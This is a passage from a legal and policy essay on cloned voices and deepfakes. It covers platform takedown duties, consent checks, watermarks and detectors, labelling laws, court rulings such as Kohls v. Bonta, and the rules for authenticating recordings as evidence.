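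A more serious danger is that platforms will remove lawful clips without waiting for a court to apply the exceptions. A platform risks at least $25,000 if it leaves up an unlawful clip after a notice, but the bill imposes no penalty for removing a lawful one. Inserra cites studies of the similar procedure in American copyright law, which found that between 5% and 70% of notices were false or improper. That range is too wide to support a forecast, but even the low end would mean many wrongful removals on a large platform.

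The bill's sponsors can point to its penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly misrepresenting a clip in a notice, which includes failing to consider the exceptions in good faith. That should deter a record company's lawyers more than an angry individual with no money. The counter-notice is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because few people will visit a notary to restore a joke and the platform can refuse anyway. US copyright law requires no notary and gives platforms a legal reason to restore material if the complainant does not sue. Adopting both features would answer much of the criticism without weakening the host's claim.

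Some of the critics' other points are overstated. The duty to filter covers later uploads that match the fingerprint of a file already reported, whereas Inserra writes that it covers all current and future content containing the replica. A new recording in the same cloned voice would need a new notice. He also cites a technology trade association's estimate that a service could owe $1 billion over about 1,300 uploads. That total is correct at $750,000 a work, but that rate applies only to a platform that made no good-faith effort to comply. At $25,000 a work, it would take 40,000 uploads to reach $1 billion.

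He fears that toolmakers could be liable for an app that animates old photographs without the consent of everyone in them. The app probably isn't "primarily designed" to copy "specifically identified" people, since its maker has no particular people in mind. The wording would be safer if it made clear that the maker, not the user, must identify them. His objection to the subpoenas is sounder, because a court clerk would issue them on the complainant's word, without a judge weighing the speaker's interest in staying anonymous. An abusive former partner or a politician could use the same form as the podcast host to identify a speaker.

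### The removal duty for intimate images

Since 19 May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly carry users' content to let people report intimate images of themselves, whether real photographs or digital forgeries, that were published without their consent. A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that its publication was not consensual. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

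The platform can act on the depicted person's word without establishing that she did not consent, and 48 hours would rarely be long enough to find out. The Act protects it from liability if it removes lawful material in good faith. There is no counter-notice, so a satirist or a consenting performer whose image disappears must persuade the platform to restore it. This bias towards removal is easier to defend for intimate images than for ordinary clones, because a day's delay does much more harm and fewer of the images contribute to public debate.

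The FTC enforces the duty, and a platform can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. A person whose request the platform ignores can complain to the agency but can't sue under the Act. Like the Act's criminal provision, the removal duty doesn't cover audio-only recordings, so it would not help the podcast host with a clone of her voice. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill that the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

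### Checking consent before publication

Under both American approaches, a platform can publish first and wait for a complaint. Chinese law starts from a similar rule. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a person whose rights a user has infringed can send the platform a notice with preliminary evidence and her real identity. The platform must promptly forward the notice to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting the clip. If it doesn't, it shares liability for the additional harm that follows. Under Article 1196, the user can reply with evidence that he did nothing wrong. The platform must then lift the measures unless the complainant sues or goes to the authorities within a reasonable time. Because restoration is mandatory, this protects the uploader better than NO FAKES would.

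Under Article 1197, a platform that knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing is jointly liable with the user, even if it received no notice. Chinese platforms also have to review much of what they carry, which makes it harder for them to claim they did not know. If a platform's staff approved an advertisement like the ones in Li's case, a court could expect them to have checked for consent, as the Beijing judges expected of the bookseller. If the cloned voice belonged to an unknown podcast guest, nothing would alert the platform to the infringement, so the guest would have to complain.

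The European Court of Justice required an earlier check in *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025. An unknown person had posted an ad on a Romanian classified-ads site, presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, which would have satisfied a notice rule, but other sites had already copied it.

The Court held that the operator shared responsibility for the woman's data under the GDPR, partly because its terms let it use, copy and pass on advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Information about a person's sex life is sensitive data even when it is false. Before publishing an advertisement that contains such data, the operator must therefore check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can prove that she explicitly consented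 or that another legal exception applies. The operator must also take security measures against copying, and the EU's usual immunity for hosting services does not exempt it from these duties.

This ruling comes closest to making a platform responsible for checking consent. It would cover a sexual deepfake in a classified advertisement, but probably not an advertisement in which the podcast host's cloned voice recommends a mattress. Her voice is personal data, but the GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive only when somebody processes it to identify a person uniquely, and playing an advertisement doesn't do that.

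The ruling's reach beyond marketplaces is also uncertain. Social networks reserve similar rights over users' posts, which supports applying it to them, but they carry far more material and much more political speech. Even for a marketplace, checking would take considerable work. For example, a site might receive 100,000 advertisements a day, ten of which contain sexual material about someone who never agreed to it. If its software found all ten but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, staff would have to examine about 1,010 advertisements. At five minutes each, that would take about 84 hours of work a day.

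Consent is also hard to prove. An advertiser can upload a forged release as easily as a user of a cloning service can tick a box falsely claiming consent, so the operator would have to verify the identities of both the advertiser and the person shown. An operator that didn't want the expense could refuse every sexual advertisement about anyone other than the advertiser. That would fully protect the woman in *Russmedia*, but it would also exclude people who had agreed to be advertised by someone else.

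## Labels, watermarks and detection before courts and lawmakers

A platform deciding whether to publish a clip in the podcast host's voice usually has only the file to examine. Provenance measures (labels, signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints) can provide some information about where the file came from. A detector is software that estimates from the sound or picture alone whether AI made the clip.

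| Measure | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Visible or audible label | Somebody stated that AI made the clip | Nothing, since anyone can cut a label out |
| Signed metadata | Who signed the file, what they stated about it, and that the content hasn't changed since | Nothing, since most files have none |
| Watermark | A particular tool marked the clip, or somebody forged its mark | Nothing, since many tools add no mark and marks can wear off |
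| Fingerprint | The clip is a copy of one already on a list | The clip isn't on the list |
| Detector | The clip resembles AI output that the software has learned to recognise | The clip resembles genuine recordings |

Labels, watermarks and detection don't show whether the host agreed to the cloning. A clone she licensed to an audiobook publisher can carry the same marks as one a stranger made with the same software. A mattress company that truthfully announces "this voice is AI-generated" still has no right to use her voice without her permission.

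### Signed metadata and a record of consent

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a cloning service that follows the standard finishes a clip, it computes a hash, a short string that changes if the audio is altered. It combines the hash with statements such as the software's name and the date, then signs the package with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the company behind the service. Anyone who receives the clip can check the signature and recompute the hash.

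The signature proves that the company made those statements, not that they are true. C2PA lets companies add custom statements, so a service could record that the host had agreed to the clip, for what purpose and until when. If the service's only evidence were a box the user had ticked, it would just be signing the user's claim. A record signed by the host herself would be much better, provided somebody had checked that the key was hers. She might also withdraw her consent after the clip had spread, so the record would have to point to an online register that platforms could check.

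A record stored in a clip's metadata can be lost by accident. Many platforms drop metadata when they convert uploads, and telephone calls transmit only sound. A platform therefore can't treat a missing record as a sign of missing consent until nearly all legitimate clips carry one.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is part of the sound or picture itself. A program makes changes too small for people to notice, and a matching decoder reads them as a string of bits. Google's SynthID marks both images and audio this way. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) reports that Microsoft's WavMark can store 32 bits in each second of speech, and that Resemble AI's open cloning model, Chatterbox, adds a watermark called PerTh to every clip by default.

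A watermark that decodes correctly is strong evidence. If unmarked speech decodes to random bits, the chance that it matches a particular 32-bit message is 1 in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. In practice, a decoder has to tolerate some damage. If it accepts up to four wrong bits, the chance rises to:

(1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960) / 2³² ≈ 1 in 104,000

That is still far better than any detector achieves. But the calculation covers only accidental errors, and Müller and Debus cite experiments in which attackers replaced a genuine watermark with a forged one almost every time. An ElevenLabs watermark therefore doesn't prove that ElevenLabs' software made the clip.

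Watermarks are also easy to lose. Established ones survive most conventional distortions, according to *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), but decoders can't reliably recover them after the sound has passed through a neural codec, a learned compression program. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that the codec converts speech into a compact code and then synthesises the whole waveform afresh, which damages a watermark more than filtering or ordinary compression does. The codec saves space by discarding details that listeners don't notice, which are the details that carry the watermark. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, point out that recordings routinely pass through such codecs, and through noise-removal software, when people store or send them.

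Newer systems train the watermark to withstand this treatment. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) describes a watermark trained with two neural codecs and reports promising results on codecs not used in training. Chernin and Fetaya also report better survival, partly because an added error-correcting code lets the decoder repair some wrong bits. In both cases, the researchers tested their own designs. A broader review cited by Müller and Debus tested 22 watermarking schemes against 109 kinds of attack, and no scheme survived them all.

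A user of an open model may not need to attack the watermark. To build their test collection, Müller and Debus generated speech with six open systems and switched off the built-in marking. A stranger who runs such a model on his laptop can choose whether his clone of the host carries a mark.

A fingerprint doesn't have this weakness, because it adds nothing to the file. A platform computes it from a reported clip and compares later uploads with it, as the removal duty in the NO FAKES bill assumes. An exact fingerprint, such as a hash, fails if the file changes at all, but a perceptual one, computed from features of the sound such as its strongest frequencies, can still match after compression. Neither would match a new sentence in the same cloned voice.

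### How well detectors work

People are poor at detecting fake speech, and they have become more suspicious of real speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares a 2021 experiment with a much larger one, in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments. Accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so listeners now mistake more than a third of real recordings for fakes. They caught only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services. A machine detector scored 94.5% on the 2026 material.

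Some commercial detectors do even better in tests. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), by the company that sells the winning product, reports three errors in 4,524 files on the firm Podonos's October 2026 leaderboard, with false alarms on 0.1% of genuine recordings. The same vendor's *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) gives reasons for caution, because such scores depend as much on the test material as on the detector. When researchers played speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again, the baseline detectors had equal error rates between 38% and 56%, where guessing would produce 50%. Eleven academic detectors scored between 40% and 50% on deepfakes from social media in 14 languages. On audio that circulated in 2024, the best of eight commercial products was 89% accurate.

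A court or platform can combine a detector's verdict with its other evidence by using odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (share of clones flagged / share of genuine recordings flagged)

Suppose other evidence suggests a one-in-ten chance that a voicemail is a clone, or odds of 1 to 9. The commercial detector that Müller and Debus tested flagged nearly all clones and 4% of genuine recordings, so a positive result multiplies the odds by about 25 and raises the chance to 74%. If somebody had re-recorded the voicemail through a loudspeaker and the detector's error rate were 40%, a positive result would multiply the odds by only 60/40, or 1.5, raising the chance to 14%.

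Watermarks can make detectors worse. A detector trained on watermarked fakes and unmarked genuine speech may learn to look for the watermark. Müller and Debus trained one detector this way and another on unmarked speech. The first missed 80% of unmarked fakes, compared with 37% for the second. The first detector also labeled 58% of watermarked genuine recordings as fake, compared with 0.3%.

They then added PerTh marks to 100 genuine English recordings, and the commercial detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 13%. The difference is nine clips, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the vendor confirmed that the detector's training data included a lot of speech with PerTh marks. Resemble AI makes PerTh and is one of Müller's affiliations, so he had little incentive to exaggerate the problem. In the voicemail example, a 13% false-alarm rate would cut the multiplier to about 8 and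 the resulting chance to 46%.

The flaw could hurt the host if somebody marked a genuine recording of her to make it look fake. Developers can fix the flaw by marking half of the fakes and half of the genuine speech in the training data. When Müller and Debus did this, adding a mark to genuine speech changed the false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

### Labelling mandates

Lawmakers in several places now require labels or hidden marks, and all four of the main start dates have passed.

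| Rule | Start date | What it requires for a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | The service adds a spoken notice or sound cue and a label in the file's metadata. Platforms check uploads for them. |
| India's amended rules for online intermediaries | 20 February 2026 | The clip opens with a spoken disclosure and carries permanent metadata or an identifier where feasible. Large platforms ask uploaders to declare AI content and check their answers. |
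| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | The provider marks output so that machines can recognise it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake discloses it. |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers with more than a million monthly users embed a hidden disclosure, offer users an optional obvious one and publish a free tool that reads the hidden one. |

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. California's duties also take effect in stages, and large platforms don't have to show users the provenance data in uploads until 2027.

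All four rules concern who or what made the clip, and none depends on whether the speaker agreed, so an advertiser could satisfy them all with an unauthorised clone of the host. They also leave gaps for people who don't want to comply. A user of a Chinese service can ask for a copy without the audible notice if he accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. EU disclosure duties don't apply to purely personal use, so they would not reach a man who clones his former partner's voice to upset her. Article 50 covers openly released systems, but a provider can't stop someone who downloads the model from switching the mark off.

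Detection results have legal consequences under China's rules. If a platform finds the metadata label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the uploader declares the content AI-generated, it tells viewers that the content may be. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI. A false alarm could therefore put a public warning on a genuine recording of the host.

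In a case before the Beijing Internet Court, a platform had decided that a user's short post was AI-generated and lacked a label, so it hid the post and suspended him from posting for a day. He said he had written it himself. The court accepted that the platform could police AI content, but ruled against it because it could not adequately explain its finding or support it with evidence. There are still few rulings on such labels. The reasoning would help a voice actor more than a writer, because an actor can often produce the studio session behind a recording.

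### Kohls v. Bonta

The leading American ruling on labels concerns elections. In 2024 Christopher Kohls made a parody video that criticised Kamala Harris using a clone of her voice, and Elon Musk reposted it. According to Bloomberg Law, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal". Kohls sued to block two new state laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655.

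AB 2839 applied to people who distributed "materially deceptive" audio or video about candidates and elections. It exempted satire only if the maker added a notice that the media had been manipulated. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, citing the Biden robocalls as an example. But because the law restricted political speech based on its content, the state had to use the least restrictive means.

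Mendez found that it had not. The law punished deception only when it could harm a candidate, not when it helped one. It let almost anyone who received a clip sue over it, even if the clip had harmed nobody. The state could instead have targeted false statements about when and where to vote, or allowed only candidates who suffered harm to sue.

Mendez rejected the label requirement separately, as compelled speech, meaning words the government forces a speaker to say. The required notice would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and he wrote that such a disclaimer "would kill the joke". California argued that the law did not cover obvious parody. Mendez pointed out that it covered anything that looked authentic, and that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' cloned voices for real ones.

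Audio is a harder case because a spoken notice takes up less of a clip than a notice that covers a screen. Mendez left the notice for audio-only clips in force in his preliminary order of October 2024. In 2025 he struck down the entire law, holding that the parts he might have saved covered too little of the problem to serve the state's purpose.

AB 2655, the law aimed at large platforms, failed in court for a different reason, its conflict with Section 230. In the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California agreed not to enforce the law against platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, so Mendez never decided whether it also violated the First Amendment.

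Given these two outcomes, a state that wants platforms to label clones has to overcome Section 230, while one that makes users label them has to overcome the First Amendment. California's AI Transparency Act faces less risk under both because it regulates the company that makes the tool and lets users choose whether to add the obvious label.

A consent law is also easier to defend than AB 2839 in one respect, because usually only the person copied, or the holder of that person's rights, can sue. A privacy group that supported California compared AB 2839 to laws against misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly". Still, the ruling on AB 2839 is one trial judge's decision about political satire. A law requiring a short label on a cloned voice in an advertisement would face a more lenient test, since American courts generally allow the government to require brief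 factual disclosures in advertising.

### Claims over stripped copyright information

Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act forbids anyone to remove "copyright management information" from a work without authority if they know or should know that doing so will help or hide infringement. This information includes the name of a performer on a sound recording. A podcast host might therefore have a claim if a developer cut her episode into training clips and discarded the title and credits. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, more than for a negligent violation of Illinois's BIPA.

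The few rulings on AI training are mixed, and the best-known ones concern text. In November 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet because they had not shown a concrete injury. Another judge in the same court let a similar claim by The Intercept proceed. In June 2025 a judge in California rejected authors' claim against Meta, reasoning that Meta could not have removed the copyright information to conceal infringement because the training was fair use. Under that reasoning, the host's claim would depend on copyright law and have little to do with her consent to cloning.

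Section 1202 probably wouldn't protect a consent record in signed metadata from platforms that discard metadata automatically. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers complained that property-listing software had stripped the metadata from their pictures. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they could not show that the company knew the removal would lead to infringement. The consent record would also have to count as copyright information. The host's name probably would, but a list of the uses she had approved might qualify only if it also set terms for using the recording.

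### Suspected fakes as evidence

Courts also have to decide whether recordings offered as evidence are genuine. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, self-represented plaintiffs submitted videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes Judge Victoria Kolakowski's reasons for concluding that two of them were AI-generated. She compared them with a video that seemed genuine and noticed a different accent and cadence, looping footage and mouth movements that didn't match the words.

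The file's metadata was also useful against the people who had submitted it, although it was unsigned and anyone could have altered it. When one plaintiff tried to blame Haas for the video, Kolakowski replied that, if the metadata was accurate, the video came from an iPhone 6 Plus running an operating system years older than Apple's AI features.

On 9 September 2025 Kolakowski dismissed the plaintiffs' case to punish them for knowingly submitting false evidence. She decided against referring them for prosecution. In early November she denied a request to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

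The case shows little about whether courts can detect better fakes, because Kolakowski caught crude ones by eye. She had suspicions about other exhibits but lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to investigate them. A good voice clone would have no mouth movements to give it away. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a forthcoming article that challenges the assumption, underlying the US evidence rules, that judges and juries can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least know when they can't.

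Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party need only offer enough evidence for a jury to find that a recording is what the party says it is. For a voice, the rule accepts the opinion of someone familiar with the speaker. That standard made sense when only a skilled impressionist could have fooled the host's mother, but she could now authenticate a fraudster's call by testifying that she recognised her daughter.

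The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted a replacement standard for authenticating recordings alleged to be AI fakes (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under draft Rule 901(c), the party alleging a fake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft commentary, recognition by a witness who knows the person would not ordinarily be enough at this second stage, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording.

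The draft's first step protects genuine recordings. Without it, a defendant caught on tape could make the other side prove that every recording was real just by saying "deepfake", a tactic lawyers call the liar's dividend. Furman cites a New York case in which a judge set aside a judgment because the defence had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were fabricated. Canadian guidance takes a similar view. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes an Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

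The committee also drafted Rule 707, which covers AI-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The rule would matter for clones because a detector's score is AI output. The party relying on the score would usually need an expert to explain it, and under the draft commentary judges should consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand". A detector that scores 99.93% on clean files would do poorly under that test if the disputed recording came from a phone held up to a speaker.

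Neither rule is in force. The committee decided in May 2026 not to move ahead with either, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. It held off on deepfakes mainly because few courts had encountered them. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed (1.6%) said they had dealt with the issue. The number could be low because fakes are rare or because nobody noticed them. OpenAI and Meta warned in October that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to tell whether recordings are genuine. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI.

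In a lawsuit over a clone, the host can usually testify that she never said the words. Her case is harder if the defendant claims that the clip is an old, genuine recording. She might then want a detector's result, a watermark or the cloning service's logs. The logs would be the best evidence, because they could show the sample, the script and the account used to order the clip.

### Records of training data

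Logs matter even more in the suits over training, where the dispute is about recordings that nobody outside the company can see. Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, an October 2026 article for IAPP, asks whether an organisation can show how a person's voice "entered, moved through and left its systems". A useful record for the host's episode would answer several of the questions in an Illinois suit:

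| Entry in the record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Web address and date of download | Whether the developer used her recording, which plaintiffs struggle to plead |
| Licence or release | Whether anyone agreed, and whether that person could agree for her |
| Processing steps | Whether software computed a speaker embedding that could identify her |
| Location of the servers | Whether the conduct took place mainly in Illinois |
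| Models trained on the clip | Which products a court order to retrain would affect |
| Date of deletion | Whether the developer met its destruction schedule |

No law in force requires a record this detailed. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary that lists the main web domains they collected data from. A model that only produces speech may fall outside that category. Even from a full summary, the host might learn that a developer had used a certain podcast platform, but not whether it had used her show.

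Developers have a reason not to keep better records, since a court could order them to hand the records to plaintiffs. A developer that has obtained releases gains from keeping them, because it can prove its case quickly, but one without releases may prefer to leave plaintiffs guessing. A court could reduce that advantage by punishing a company that destroys relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but American courts don't generally penalise a company for never having created them.

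A searchable record need not contain any voiceprints. The host could give a developer the address of her podcast feed and ask whether the record includes it, without anyone analysing her voice. That search would miss copies of her episodes that other people uploaded elsewhere. It would also miss her guest appearances on other shows, unless she remembered and supplied those addresses too.
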